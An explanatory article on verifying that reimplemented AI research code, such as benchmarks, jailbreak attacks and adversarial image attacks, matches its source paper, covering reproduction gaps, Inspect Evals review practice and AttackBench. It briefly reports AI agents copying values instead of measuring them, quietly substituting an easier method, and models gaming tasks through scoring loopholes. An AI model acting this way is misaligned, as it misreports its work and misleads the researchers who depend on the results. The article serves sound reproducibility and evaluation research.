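# Checking that reimplemented research code matches its source paper

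## What it means for reimplemented code to match a paper

A reimplementation is new code that carries out a method or evaluation from an earlier publication, called the source paper. If the paper's authors released their own code, that code is the reference repository. In AI safety research, the reimplementation is often an evaluation, which gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers, or an attack (a "jailbreak"), which tries to make a model comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse.

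Fidelity is how closely a reimplementation follows the source paper or the reference repository. Low fidelity is easy to miss because a program that skips a step or stops too early will usually still print a believable score and raise no error message. A departure like this is called a silent error.

The victim model is the model that an attack runs against. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests on which the attack succeeds under a stated criterion. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading because the rate counts requests, not attacks, so a request counts as one success whether it took one attempt or several hundred.

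The reproduction gap is the reproduced result minus the published one, in percentage points. Gaps of +12 on one attack and −12 on another average to zero even though neither result matches, so the average absolute gap should be reported alongside the average signed gap.

### Why researchers rewrite published code

Papers often have no public code to reuse. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) counted public code for papers at five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences from 2021 to 2025. The share of papers with code fell at all five in 2025. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn 30 published attacks into working code, and 8 of them had to be built from the paper's text alone.

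Where code exists, it may not fit the framework a research group uses to run everything else. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues maintain one such framework, lm-eval. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), they describe a "reimplementation step" that nearly every benchmark goes through on its way to wide use, as people adapt it to their own models and codebases. Some popular benchmarks are also older than the models people now test on them. Their creators expected a model to train on a supplied training set first, so no original code exists for simply prompting a chatbot with the questions.

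New models also create work. *What Survives the Next Model?* (2026) tested whether a single prompt to a language model could do the job of 35 published techniques. Each source paper had its own metrics and correct answers, so each technique needed a separate evaluator, and creating these was the most laborious phase of the project.

Finally, a researcher may change a method on purpose so that every model gets the same treatment. *JudgeArena* (2026) runs several well-known benchmarks with one common judging procedure in place of the original ones. This is a documented choice, not an error, but the resulting scores are not comparable with the published leaderboards, so anyone checking the code can't use the published numbers as targets.

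### Three questions that are easy to confuse

There are three separate questions to ask about reimplemented code: whether it runs, whether it gives the published number, and whether it does what the paper describes. People confuse these questions, but answering yes to one doesn't settle the others.

The best evidence comes from *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which studied 1,463 published results from 36 machine learning papers. Five people independently tried to reproduce each result, starting from the original released code. In 183 cases (12.5%), the experiment ran but its numbers were incompatible with the published result. For example, the data loader released with a model-pruning paper gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. The program didn't crash, but it produced a loss (an error measure, lower is better) of 8.898, compared with 2.303 in the paper. With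 the right labels, the loss was 2.288.

Code can produce a paper's number without doing the paper's computation, so a matching number alone doesn't show that the code matches the paper. Wang and colleagues also had AI agents reproduce the 1,029 results that the human team had matched, and gave a separate auditing model the logs and scripts. One agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash working from the released code, produced 869 numbers in the acceptable range. The auditor rejected 173 of them, for reasons such as copying a value instead of measuring it or substituting a different computation. A second auditing model rejected only 119 of the same 869, so the exact count is uncertain, but both auditors rejected more than a tenth of the numbers.

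Agents that write their own code can go wrong before they start coding. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, one agent was told to measure a particular method. It chose another method from the same paper because that one was easier to implement, and reported the easier method's number. More generally, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) warn in *SCICOQA* that generated code can run perfectly and score well while implementing something fundamentally different from the paper.

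Careful code can also miss the published score. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a report on a family of language models, compares results from rewritten evaluation code with 18 published scores. The median difference was only about two points, but two coding scores were off by roughly 13. The report attributes both to different choices about how to generate or clean up the model's answers. Fang and colleagues found that the core logic of their version of the ISA attack already matched the reference repository, yet its attack success rate was 56% against a published 72%. They suspect the gap comes from details around the attack, such as message formatting and limits on output length.

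Correct code may not run. One agent in the ReproBridge study failed on six results because it could not install compatible software libraries for its graphics processor. With the right library versions, the same code ran unedited and gave the published values.

Wang and colleagues write the relation between number and method as an equation:

Y = μ + D + ε

Y is the score from one attempt, μ is the average score a faithful run would give, D is the shift caused by departures from the specified experiment, and ε is random variation. The published score is one noisy observation of μ. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the effect of ε but not D, so the average of fifty runs of an incorrect program can be precise and still be wrong.

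Noise can hide D as well. Their test accepts a score within about three standard deviations of the mean of five reference runs, or within 1% of that mean if that range is wider. If the reference runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, a departure that changes the score by 4 points will often pass.

### What to compare the code with

A paper's text rarely contains enough detail to establish whether reimplemented code matches it. Biderman and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Averaging over questions instead of subjects changes the result by several percentage points, and papers often omit which method was used. The layout of the prompt can matter far more. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% on a set of science questions with one common layout and 72.4% with another. Details like these may be in an appendix, so a reviewer who skips the appendices is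 checking the code against an incomplete specification.

The reference repository fills many gaps but also has some of its own. Hicsonmez and colleagues note that public code sometimes lacks processing that helped to produce the published score, such as combining the outputs of several models. In their literature review, Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of attack success rate (ASR) are frequently ambiguous and that the accompanying code often leaves out the calculation.

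Published results are a useful standard only when the new run copies the original conditions. When it doesn't, the reimplementer can still email the authors for help. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that the researcher Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers without looking at official code. He succeeded with 63.5% overall, and with 85% of those whose authors helped. Authors who answer emails may also write clearer papers, so the help itself may not explain the whole difference.

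When a paper and its repository seem to disagree, it helps to check whether they actually conflict before choosing which to follow. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), a study of automated reproduction in social science, has its checking model distinguish contradictions, where the paper gives one procedure and the code follows another, from omissions, where the code contains a detail that the paper never mentions. An omission is normally not a conflict, so the repository can supply the detail. Baumgärtner and Gurevych also count the opposite case, where the paper describes a step that the code lacks.

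Contradictions between the paper and the code are harder to handle, and they are not rare. A model-assisted search of the ReproBridge papers found 238 of them, involving 669 results, though no human validated the list. In one case the learning rate was 10⁻⁴ in the paper and 10⁻³ in the code. Wang and colleagues follow the paper and flag the conflict. Fang and colleagues also put the paper first, and turn to the repository where the paper is ambiguous. For benchmarks, Biderman and colleagues' lm-eval uses whatever procedure the companies and groups that train language models broadly agree on, and otherwise a clear official implementation. They want scores that people can compare with everyone else's, rather than a test of the original design.

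The right choice therefore depends on the purpose and on why the paper and code diverged. Baumgärtner and Gurevych list some innocent reasons: one person wrote the text and another the code, the authors simplified the description for readability, or they changed the code later and never updated the manuscript. If the description is a simplification, the repository produced the published number, and code that follows the paper literally will not reproduce it. If the code changed after publication, the current repository may not reproduce it either. The reviewer's decision belongs in writing next to the code, or the next reader will take it for a mistake.

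### The four basic checks

A person can check reimplemented code by reading it line by line against the source paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues timed a small version of this, in which five experienced reviewers inspected and ran the code that computes a paper's metrics. A short script took about 5 minutes, and a longer one took 45 minutes to an hour. Those times cover only the scoring code, and a whole attack also has prompts, loops and settings to check.

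In a static audit, the reviewer, which can be a language model, reads code against a specification without running it. The auditor in Jailbreak Foundry checks the algorithm's steps, prompts, default settings, formulas and limits on attempts, and rejects the code if any required element is missing or altered. This is fast, but a clean report is only as reliable as the auditor's ability to find mismatches. Baumgärtner and Gurevych observe that a human can filter out false alarms, while a missed mismatch goes unnoticed and gives false assurance.

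In a **paper-matched run**, the researcher copies the source paper's dataset, model, settings and scoring, runs the new code and computes the reproduction gap. The cost grows with the number of requests multiplied by the number of attempts per request, so an attack with many retries quickly becomes expensive.

Researchers can check a reimplementation by giving the old and new code the same inputs and comparing their outputs at each stage, instead of waiting for the final score. Software engineers call this differential testing. *An Experience Report on Machine Learning Reproducibility* (2021) recommends loading the original model's trained weights into the new version first, so that randomness in training doesn't affect the comparison. Engineers in *Challenges and Practices of Deep Learning Model Reengineering* (2023) fed random numbers to both versions of a function and expected the same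 output, apart from rounding differences. They found the method hard to use when the two versions organised the same model differently or when a stage was random by design.

Tran and Dang (2026) give an example of this last check in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*. They trained a small language model on medical questions with two independently written sets of software, compared the two at several stages, and found 17 faults. Fixing two arithmetic faults changed the model's loss on unseen text by 0.0003. The most damaging fault was that one version laid out the training text in a generic chat format instead of the format the model already knew. Fixing that changed the loss by 0.15, about 500 times as much, yet every training metric had looked normal before the fix. This is a single case study, but a fault like that one is easy to see by printing the exact text that each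 version feeds to the model for a handful of examples. Comparing versions this way requires working original code, which rules it out for the eight attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt from text alone.

### A worked example: half the attempts

In a hypothetical paper, an attack makes up to 10 independent attempts per request, each with a 20% chance of success, and a request counts as a success if any attempt works. The attack fails only if all 10 attempts fail, so its attack success rate (ASR) is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89.3%. If a reimplementation allows only 5 attempts, the ASR drops to 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67.2%, a reproduction gap of about −22 points. This gap occurs even though the prompts and judge are correct and the program raises no error.

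Unequal attempt limits have distorted real comparisons in this way. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported an attack success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The new attack had 392 tries at each request, and the rival had one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

Line-by-line reading would catch the missing attempts if the paper states the limit of 10 and the reader traces the limit in the code to its final value, which may be set in a configuration file far from the loop that uses it. If the 10 appears only in the repository, someone reading the paper alone has no reason to object to a 5. A model's static audit has the same weakness. A checklist helps, and the one in Jailbreak Foundry explicitly covers attempt counts, restarts and retries, but the auditor still needs a specification that includes the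 limit of 10.

The paper-matched run can show that the rewrite underperforms, but not why. On 100 requests, chance moves the rewrite's attack success rate by about 5 points (one standard deviation), so a 22-point shortfall is very hard to attribute to luck. A researcher could still blame a stricter judge or an updated victim model. The shortfall is also this large only if the victim is fairly resistant. Against a weaker model, where each attempt has a 60% chance of success, 10 attempts give a 99.99% success rate and 5 attempts give 99.0%, a gap too small for anyone to investigate.

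Worse, a second error could cancel the first. Suppose the rewrite also has a lenient judge that wrongly passes one in five failed attempts. Each attempt now has a 36% chance of counting as a success (the original 20% plus a fifth of the remaining 80%). Five such attempts give 1 − 0.64⁵, which is exactly 89.3% again, so the reproduction gap is zero even though the code has two silent errors.

Comparing intermediate outputs would catch the missing attempts even then, if the comparison covers enough requests. The old code makes a sixth attempt only when the first five fail, which happens on 32.8% of requests. With three test requests, there is a 30% chance that none reaches a sixth attempt and the two logs look alike. With ten requests, the chance is about 2%. Fang and colleagues used three requests to make this kind of comparison for an attack that rewords a request up to 20 times. One of the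 three failed all 20 times in both versions, which confirmed that the new code had kept the limit. If all three had succeeded early, the logs would have matched whether or not the new code had kept the limit.

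## Inspect Evals: human review and result matching for rewritten benchmarks

Inspect Evals is a public collection of AI evaluations that run in Inspect AI, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI started the collection in 2024 with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. Arcadia Impact managed it under contract to UK AISI from January 2025. By November 2026 the maintainer was Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, according to the package page for UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026).

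Inspect Evals held more than 90 evaluations by September 2025. A funding proposal from that autumn, Arcadia Impact's *inspect evals*, lists UK AISI, its US counterpart CAISI, the evaluation group METR and the think tank RAND among the users. Some of them run the evaluations before a new model's release, so an error in one rewritten benchmark can affect several organisations' results. Users told Arcadia Impact that they didn't fully trust the implementations and repeated the quality checks themselves. The problems they reported included unnoticed failures, such as badly configured tools and models gaming a task.

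### How a benchmark gets rewritten

Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* divides the work into four phases: research, design review, planning and coding. The contributor picks a benchmark with at least one published result to compare against, then looks for existing code in the reference repository or another framework such as lm-eval.

The design review happens before any coding. The contributor works out which part of the dataset to use, how the prompts look, how the scores combine and what a trivial program that leaves every answer blank would score. They also log each design decision, the reason for it and its likely effect on results. A reviewer can later use this log to check whether a departure from the source paper was deliberate.

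The plan then gives a way to check each part of the code. For the data, the contributor compares the number of items with the number in the source paper. For the prompts, they run five to ten items on a cheap model and compare the exact text with the paper's description. For the scoring, they recompute a few scores by hand and test awkward cases such as ties and invalid answers. The finished documentation includes a small table comparing the new results with the published ones, and a list of known deviations.

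### The checks in 2025

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the maintainers ran this process with volunteers during the first eight months. Volunteers joined five-week groups, each with one technical project manager and five to ten engineers.

Each volunteer began with a development plan covering the evaluation's scope, method, scoring and verification. The project manager and another volunteer reviewed it before coding started. A misreading of the source paper is easiest to fix at this stage, but the reviewers can only catch it if they have read the paper closely.

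Volunteers then paired up to check each other's code on part of the data. Unit tests, which run small pieces of code on inputs with known answers, covered any custom tools and scoring functions. Other tests confirmed that the program could still download outside resources such as datasets. If a programmer has misunderstood the paper, the unit tests will usually contain the same mistake, because they check the code against the programmer's own understanding of the method.

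Next, someone read the logs of what the model received and answered, to confirm that a strong model or a person could complete the tasks. Logs can reveal broken tools, which make a model look incapable, and scoring loopholes, which make it look better than it is. Reading them matters most for agentic evaluations, where a model takes many actions with tools, because these often have few tasks and a model may fail all of them. A score of zero could mean that the benchmark is hard or that it is broken, so Abbas and colleagues required contributors to check the logs for obvious, fixable causes.

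The last check was a limited version of a paper-matched run. Contributors ran leading models on part of the dataset and compared the scores with reference results, allowing a "+/-5% deviation". Abbas and colleagues don't specify whether this means percentage points or 5% of the published score. The two readings give similar ranges for a published score of 80% (75–85% and 76–84%), but very different ranges for a published score of 10% (5–15% and 9.5–10.5%). On 100 items, the 9.5–10.5% range includes only one possible score, 10 out of 100, which a correct rewrite would get only about 13% of the time.

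Any result outside the tolerance required an investigation. Abbas and colleagues call this "fairly common" and blame source papers that leave out model settings, such as the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) or the exact model version. They also note that contributors had to repeat the manual tests whenever the code changed.

Contributors were supposed to run the full dataset when feasible, but to limit cost they often used random subsets of at most $100 or 10–20% of the data. That budget covers many multiple-choice questions but far fewer long agent runs or generated images. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that subsets add noise and can miss rare but important cases.

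If a fault affects 1% of a large dataset, a random subset of 100 items has about a 37% chance of containing no affected item. Even if one does appear, the fault will probably change the score by only a point or two, which is well within the tolerance, so someone has to find the fault in the code or in a log. As a partial remedy for future work, Abbas and colleagues suggest sampling separately from each difficulty level or task type so that small categories always appear.

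### What a five-point tolerance can detect

The noise from small subsets limits how much a matching score can prove. The calculations here read the tolerance as percentage points.

Suppose a model's true score on a benchmark is 50%, and a contributor tests a rewrite on 100 random items. The standard error, which measures how far the score typically strays by chance, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

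Five points is one standard error, so if the published score is exact, about 68% of correct rewrites will score within 5 points of it and nearly a third will fail.

Now suppose the rewrite has a fault that lowers its true score to 40%. It still passes whenever luck lifts the measured score by 5 to 15 points, and this happens about 16% of the time. (These figures use the normal approximation. An exact count that accepts scores of 45 and 55 gives 73% and 18%.)

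More items improve both figures:

| Items tested | Standard error (points) | Correct rewrite passes | Rewrite with a 10-point fault passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 52% | 22% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 68% | 16% |
| 400 | 2.5 | 95% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 99.8% | under 0.1% |

A five-point tolerance works well with 400 items but badly with 50. A 10% subset has 400 items only if the full dataset has 4,000 items.

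False alarms are a problem too. If 20 of 100 rewrites have a 10-point fault and each rewrite is tested on 100 items, about 17 of the faulty ones fail the check, but so do about 25 of the 80 correct ones. More than half of the investigations would then be of correct rewrites. Missing model settings probably explain many of the deviations the maintainers saw, but with subsets this small, chance alone would produce a lot of them. An investigator who expects to find a missing temperature setting may also accept that explanation when the real cause is a bug.

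The published score also has sampling error. If it came from a different set of 100 items, the standard error of the difference between the two scores rises to 7.1 points, and a correct rewrite passes only about 52% of the time.

### Repeated runs and item-by-item pairing

Running the same items several times reduces only part of this noise. A model may answer the same question differently on each run, and averaging over runs reduces that variation. But the subset may also contain unusually easy or hard questions, and repeating those questions doesn't change which ones they are. With N items and K runs of each, the standard error satisfies

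SE² = (B + W/K) / N

B is the variance between items, meaning how much their average scores differ. W is the variance within items, meaning how much the result on one item changes from run to run.

If B = 0.16 and W = 0.09, which add up to the 0.25 in the example above, the standard error with 100 items is 5.0 points for one run and 4.1 for ten. More runs cannot reduce it below 4.0.

Abbas and colleagues use the same split to decide how many times to run each item. They run 100 random items ten times each, estimate the two variances, and choose a K large enough to make W/K much smaller than B. In this example, six runs per item reduce W/K to 0.015, less than a tenth of B. After that, the money is better spent on new items than on more runs.

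Pairing deals with the other part of the noise. Instead of comparing two overall scores, the researcher compares results item by item, so a hard question is equally hard for both sides. Abbas and colleagues present this as a way to compare two models, but it also works for two versions of a benchmark, provided that the reference repository still runs or its authors released results for each item. For each item i, dᵢ is the new score minus the old one. The average of the dᵢ is the reproduction gap, and its standard error is

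SE = SD(d) / √N

where SD(d) is the standard deviation of those differences.

With the same numbers, two correct versions that each run once on the same 100 items will disagree on about 18 of them by chance. The standard error of the gap between their scores is then 4.2 points, compared with 7.1 if they run on separate sets of items. Running both versions ten times on the same items reduces the standard error to 1.3 points, so a 10-point fault is more than seven standard errors. That takes 2,000 model answers instead of 100, which costs little for multiple-choice questions but is often too expensive for agents.

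Pairing also produces a list of the items on which the versions disagree, so a reviewer can start by reading those. An overall gap of −8 points doesn't show where the problem is.

### A rule that was only in the code

The port of the MACHIAVELLI benchmark to Inspect Evals shows why someone still has to read the original code. MACHIAVELLI measures how often a model behaves unethically while pursuing a goal. The model plays text adventure games, choosing from numbered options to earn achievements, and the benchmark counts actions such as killing, stealing and spying.

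The contributor who rewrote the benchmark discovered two details. One was that the model sees only the current scene, with no history of the game. The source paper mentions this briefly, so it is easy to miss. Many chat frameworks keep the whole conversation by default, so a careless rewrite would show the model earlier scenes that the original players didn't see.

The other detail was a fallback rule that picks an option at random when the program can't find a valid option number in the model's answer. The contributor found no mention of this rule in the paper, which makes it a paper omission.

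The rule can change scores considerably. MACHIAVELLI scales its results so that a player choosing at random gets 100, and lower scores are better for unethical actions. Suppose a model would score 60 if the program could parse all its answers, but a fifth of them contain no valid number. Its score becomes roughly 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 68, ignoring how each choice affects later scenes, so the model looks less ethical because it formats its answers badly. A rewrite that prompted the model again, or ended the game, would give a different but equally plausible score.

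The contributor found that Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, nearly always broke the required format by beginning its answers with a remark that it needed to think, despite instructions to give only a number. The contributor also ran the Claude models through Inspect's built-in multiple-choice component, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the paper's.

The other checks in the 2025 process could easily miss the fallback rule. A plan based on the paper wouldn't include it, and neither would unit tests written from that plan. Logs from the new version would show the unreadable answers but not how the original handled them. A score comparison wouldn't reveal that the rule was missing if the test model always answered with a valid number.

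### When the surrounding software changes the score

A rewrite can also use the right questions and scoring rules and still change the test, because an agent's score depends on the software around it. Robert Amanfu has moved two biology benchmarks to Inspect. *ReconBench* (Amanfu, 2026) traced the main failure on a test about heart-cell signalling to a mismatch in extraction format, not to weak reasoning by the models. Amanfu's longer account of a port, published earlier, in April 2026, covers scBench, which asks agents to analyse data on gene activity in single cells. The port includes only the 30 public tasks of the benchmark's 394.

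Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 15 of the 30 tasks (50%) in the original software and 30% in an early version of the port. Several differences could have contributed:

- The original allowed 100 steps, each made up of a model message and a reply from the software. The port allowed 100 messages in total, which halved the number of turns.
- The port cut off the output of tools at 16 kilobytes, while the original kept about a megabyte. A model could lose the end of a long table without any error message.
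- The port offered a separate Python tool that forgot its variables after every call, so models got errors when they referred to data they had already loaded.
- The first prompt in the port named the field and listed useful software libraries. This made the test easier, so it partly hid the effect of the other changes.

The difference in message limits would be especially hard to catch in a quick static audit, because both versions contain a limit of 100. To notice it, a reader has to know what each program counts.

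Thirty tasks were too few to tell from the score alone whether anything was wrong. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the 20-point gap is about 12.5 points, so the gap is only 1.6 standard errors. Amanfu found the causes by comparing the two setups and reading logs. When the port ran the original agent program instead of its own substitute, the scores moved closer together.

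Amanfu also tested a scoring rule that accepted answers from the chat as well as from files. It raised pass rates by about ten percent, but Amanfu dropped it to stay faithful to the original, which gives credit only if the agent saves its answer to a file.

### Reviews by agents in 2026

By early 2026, Inspect Evals' maintainers relied on language models for much of the reviewing. Their *Evaluation Checklist* required three kinds of review with every new evaluation. Contributors could write these themselves, but the maintainers recommended using a coding agent.

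For the quality review, the agent reads the evaluation's files and compares them with the repository's standards for code, tests, scoring and documentation. It doesn't run the evaluation, and the checks don't require anything from outside the repository. Unlike the model audits of attack code in Jailbreak Foundry, the review therefore doesn't compare the code with the source paper, so tidy, well-tested code that implements the wrong method could pass.

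The validity review checks the evaluation's name, dataset and scoring to determine whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. This can reveal a bad benchmark, but it doesn't show whether the rewrite matches the paper, because a valid rewrite may still differ from the paper and a flawed one may have accurately copied the paper's flaws.

The transcript review covers the logs of actual runs, with a separate analysis for each model. If a run has more than 100 items, the agent may read a random 100. Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, the instruction file for these agents, lists what the standard scan looks for:

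- failures with an outside cause, such as a network fault or missing software
- correct answers that failed because of their format
- successes through a loophole
- refusals on ethical or safety grounds

The maintainers want such problems in at most 10% of items, and ideally at most 5%. They say the scan is faster than human review but may miss subtler issues.

The logs come from test runs on three models, which the contributor picks from at least two companies, preferably choosing models that can show whether the rewrite reproduces the paper's results. Each model runs on the full dataset or $5 worth of computing, whichever is cheaper, with a minimum of 20 items. If an evaluation costs more than 25 cents per item, $5 won't cover the minimum, and the contributor has to find more money or ask the maintainers for it. With 20 items and a true score of 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage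 points. A run that small can show that the program works and that models can answer, but it can't reliably detect a fault that shifts the score by 10 points.

A human maintainer then reviewed the code, suggested fixes and decided whether to accept it. This was the last chance to notice a departure from the source paper, and Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* gave reviewers some help. It tells contributors to let most errors crash the program because "failing fast is better than silently running broken code," and it recommends pinning each dataset to an exact version. When a model acts as judge to compare systems, the guide suggests collecting 50 to 100 human ratings, or ratings from a stronger judge, to check whether the model's scores can be trusted.

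### The end of central review for new evaluations

This process soon ended for new evaluations, because the maintainers stopped accepting new evaluation code on 8 May 2026. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories and add a listing to a central register. In Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, the maintainers explain that the collection had grown past 120 evaluations and they could no longer maintain quality and compatibility in a single package. Different evaluations needed conflicting versions of the same software. Thorough checks were the only way they knew to guarantee quality, but requiring them for every submission created too much friction. Staffing was already a worry in autumn 2025, when UK AISI's contract covered about 1.2 full-time staff instead of the three Arcadia Impact had asked for. Other funders gave $50,000 to make up the difference.

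The checks for a listing are much lighter. Automated tests confirm that the repository is public and that the listing points to one fixed version of the code. Anthropic's Claude then checks that the tasks exist and look runnable, that the description matches the code, and that the code isn't malicious. The Inspect Evals guide to the register doesn't list a comparison with the source paper among these checks, and submissions no longer have to meet the older quality guidelines. Users of a registered rewrite therefore need to look for the author's own evidence that it matches the paper.

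After the May change, Inspect Evals still welcomed bug fixes to evaluations already in its collection, according to its *Technical Contribution Guide*. A model reviews each fix first, and a person must review and test any model-written code before submitting it. The maintainers also ask contributors to compare their results with those of any existing reference implementation and document any differences.

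The policy has since become stricter. By 25 September, the package page for UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) carried a notice that the project accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved in advance. The 23 November release has the same notice, which includes no reason for the restriction. People without approval can report a problem and upload logs that demonstrate it, which the maintainers use to judge its severity and cause. Logs are good evidence of a crash or a broken tool, but weaker evidence of a fault like a missing fallback rule. To show that a rule is missing, a user would also have to point to the line in the reference repository that the rewrite left out.

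## AttackBench: one published attack, several library versions

A reviewer at Inspect Evals usually has one rewrite of a benchmark and a published score to compare it with. For attacks on image classifiers, researchers can also compare versions with each other, because several libraries contain their own version of the same published attack. They can run all the versions under the same conditions and see which ones differ from the rest. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) did this for 20 attacks in *AttackBench* and found that versions with the same name can differ greatly in strength.

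### How a gradient-based attack works

An image classifier gives a score to each possible label, such as "cat" or "truck", and picks the label with the highest score. It receives the image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. An attacker looks for a small change to these numbers, called a perturbation, that makes the classifier pick a wrong label. The changed image is called an adversarial example.

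Random changes rarely work, so a gradient-based attack calculates which changes will help. It uses a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to a mistake. The gradient of the loss shows how a small change to each colour value would raise or lower it. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats four steps:

1. Run the image through the model to get the label scores (a forward pass).
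2. Work backwards through the model to get the gradient (a backward pass).
3. Change the image slightly in a direction that lowers the loss.
4. If the total change is now larger than a set limit, ε, or a colour value is outside its valid range, move the image back to the nearest permitted one.

There are several ways to measure the size of a change to an image. The ℓ0 norm counts the altered values, ℓ1 adds up how much each value changed, ℓ2 is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one value. If an attack alters ten values by 0.1 each, the change measures 10 under ℓ0, 1 under ℓ1, 0.32 under ℓ2 and 0.1 under ℓ∞.

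Researchers use these attacks to test defences and report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under attack. If the attack is weak, it misses adversarial examples, and the researcher credits the defence for the attack's failure. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-evaluated a defence that combines several neural networks. The original test used only 10 steps of PGD and gave a robust accuracy of 48%. With 100 steps, the same model's robust accuracy was 0%.

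A weak reimplementation can also mislead people who develop attacks. If they compare a new attack with a faulty version of an old one, the new attack looks like a bigger advance than it is.

### The libraries, models and query budget

Cinà and colleagues took attacks from six libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, AdvLib, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), Torchattacks and DeepRobust. They added the inventors' original code where it was available. This gave them 102 implementations, counting an attack separately for each norm.

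They ran all 102 against five classifiers for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos in ten categories, and 35 of them against four classifiers for ImageNet, which has larger photos and many more categories. Each group includes one undefended model. One of the defended CIFAR-10 models hides useful gradients, and the researchers included it to see which attacks would still work. That makes 650 combinations, but the paper reports 815.

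AttackBench limits every attack to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward and backward passes together. A limit on steps would be less fair, because some attacks use more passes per step than others. The researchers put each model inside a small program that counts the passes and stops the attack at the limit. The program also keeps the best adversarial example found so far and labels each image with a unique code so that results can be matched image by image.

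The researchers left the library code unchanged and mostly kept its default settings, but adjusted the number of steps to fit the budget. With 1,000 test images, one implementation can use up to two million passes on each model, which is feasible for small classifiers but would take a lot of compute for large models.

Some attacks search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model. Others, including PGD, only try to fool it within a limit, ε, that the user picks in advance. To compare the two kinds, Cinà and colleagues ran each fixed-limit attack at up to ten values of ε. They halved ε after a success and doubled it after a failure. Once they had a value that worked and one that didn't, they used the remaining tries to narrow the range between them. All the tries shared the same 2,000 passes.

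### The optimality score

Suppose ρₐ(ε) is the model's robust accuracy when attack *a* can make changes up to size ε. Robust accuracy falls as ε grows, and it falls sooner under a stronger attack. The area under this curve therefore measures the attack's weakness across all sizes up to some maximum ε₀:

AUSECₐ = ∫ ρₐ(ε) dε, from 0 to ε₀

The name stands for "area under the security evaluation curve". For comparison, the researchers build an imaginary best attack, *a\**, by taking the smallest successful perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. They set ε₀ to the smallest size at which *a\** fools the model on every image. The attack's **local optimality** on that model is then

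ξₐ = (ρ·ε₀ − AUSECₐ) / (ρ·ε₀ − AUSECₐ*)

where ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images. An attack that achieves nothing leaves an area of ρ·ε₀ and scores 0. An attack that matches the best known result on every image scores 1, or 100%. **Global optimality** is the average of this score over the models.

For example, suppose a model labels three images correctly, and the smallest known perturbations that fool it are 2, 4 and 6, so ε₀ is 6. A weaker attack needs perturbations of 4, 5 and 6. The area under the curve is 5 for the weaker attack and 4 for the best one, so the weaker attack's optimality is (6 − 5) / (6 − 4), or 50%. At a limit of 6, both attacks succeed on all three images, so the attack success rate would not distinguish them.

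The score depends on which attacks are in the pool. If every tested attack misses a small perturbation, *a\** misses it too, so an attack can score 100% without being the best possible.

### How side-by-side runs expose faults

Different versions of one attack should perform about equally well on the same models, images and budget. If one version scores far below the others, the cause is probably in its code or default settings. The researcher can then read only the code that might explain the gap.

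Pass counts can also help reveal a mismatch with the original code. When Torchattacks' version of the APGD attack processed images in batches, it made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it never calculated a gradient. On one defended CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞, it succeeded on 10.1% of images, compared with 100% for the original code. When it processed one image at a time, it made about 800 forward and 780 backward passes and matched the original at the top of the ranking.

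The optimality score would have been a poor guide here, because the broken run is listed at 61.7% even though the formula gives 0 to an attack that finds nothing new. It's safer to look at success rates and pass counts as well.

Pass counts also help find code that gives the right answer inefficiently. To get the gradient of the difference between two label scores, ART's version of the Carlini–Wagner attack calculates each score's gradient and subtracts one from the other, which takes two backward passes. Subtracting the scores first would give the same gradient in one pass. Comparing the outputs of each step would not reveal the problem, but the extra pass leaves fewer steps for an attack with a fixed budget. On one defended model under ℓ2, ART's version succeeded on 61% of images and AdvLib's on 99.9%, although other settings may explain part of that gap.

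### APGD: five restarts instead of one

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced Auto-PGD (APGD) in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. To prevent misleading results from badly tuned attacks, APGD adjusts its own step size. It still has other settings, including the number of restarts. In a restart, the attack begins again from a new random point near the original image, in case the previous attempt got stuck.

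On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ1 norm, the original code and AdvLib's version both have a global optimality of 90.9%, while ART's version has about 26%. Cinà and colleagues read the code and found that ART uses five restarts by default, while the other two use one.

Under a fixed budget, more restarts can weaken an attack, although they normally strengthen it by giving it more chances. Suppose the smallest perturbation that fools the model on some image has size 1, and the search begins at 10, as it does for ℓ1 in AttackBench. With 2,000 passes and ten tries, each try gets 200 passes. With one start per try, the attack succeeds at 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 and fails at 0.625. The five remaining tries are enough to narrow the range to within about 0.02 of the true value.

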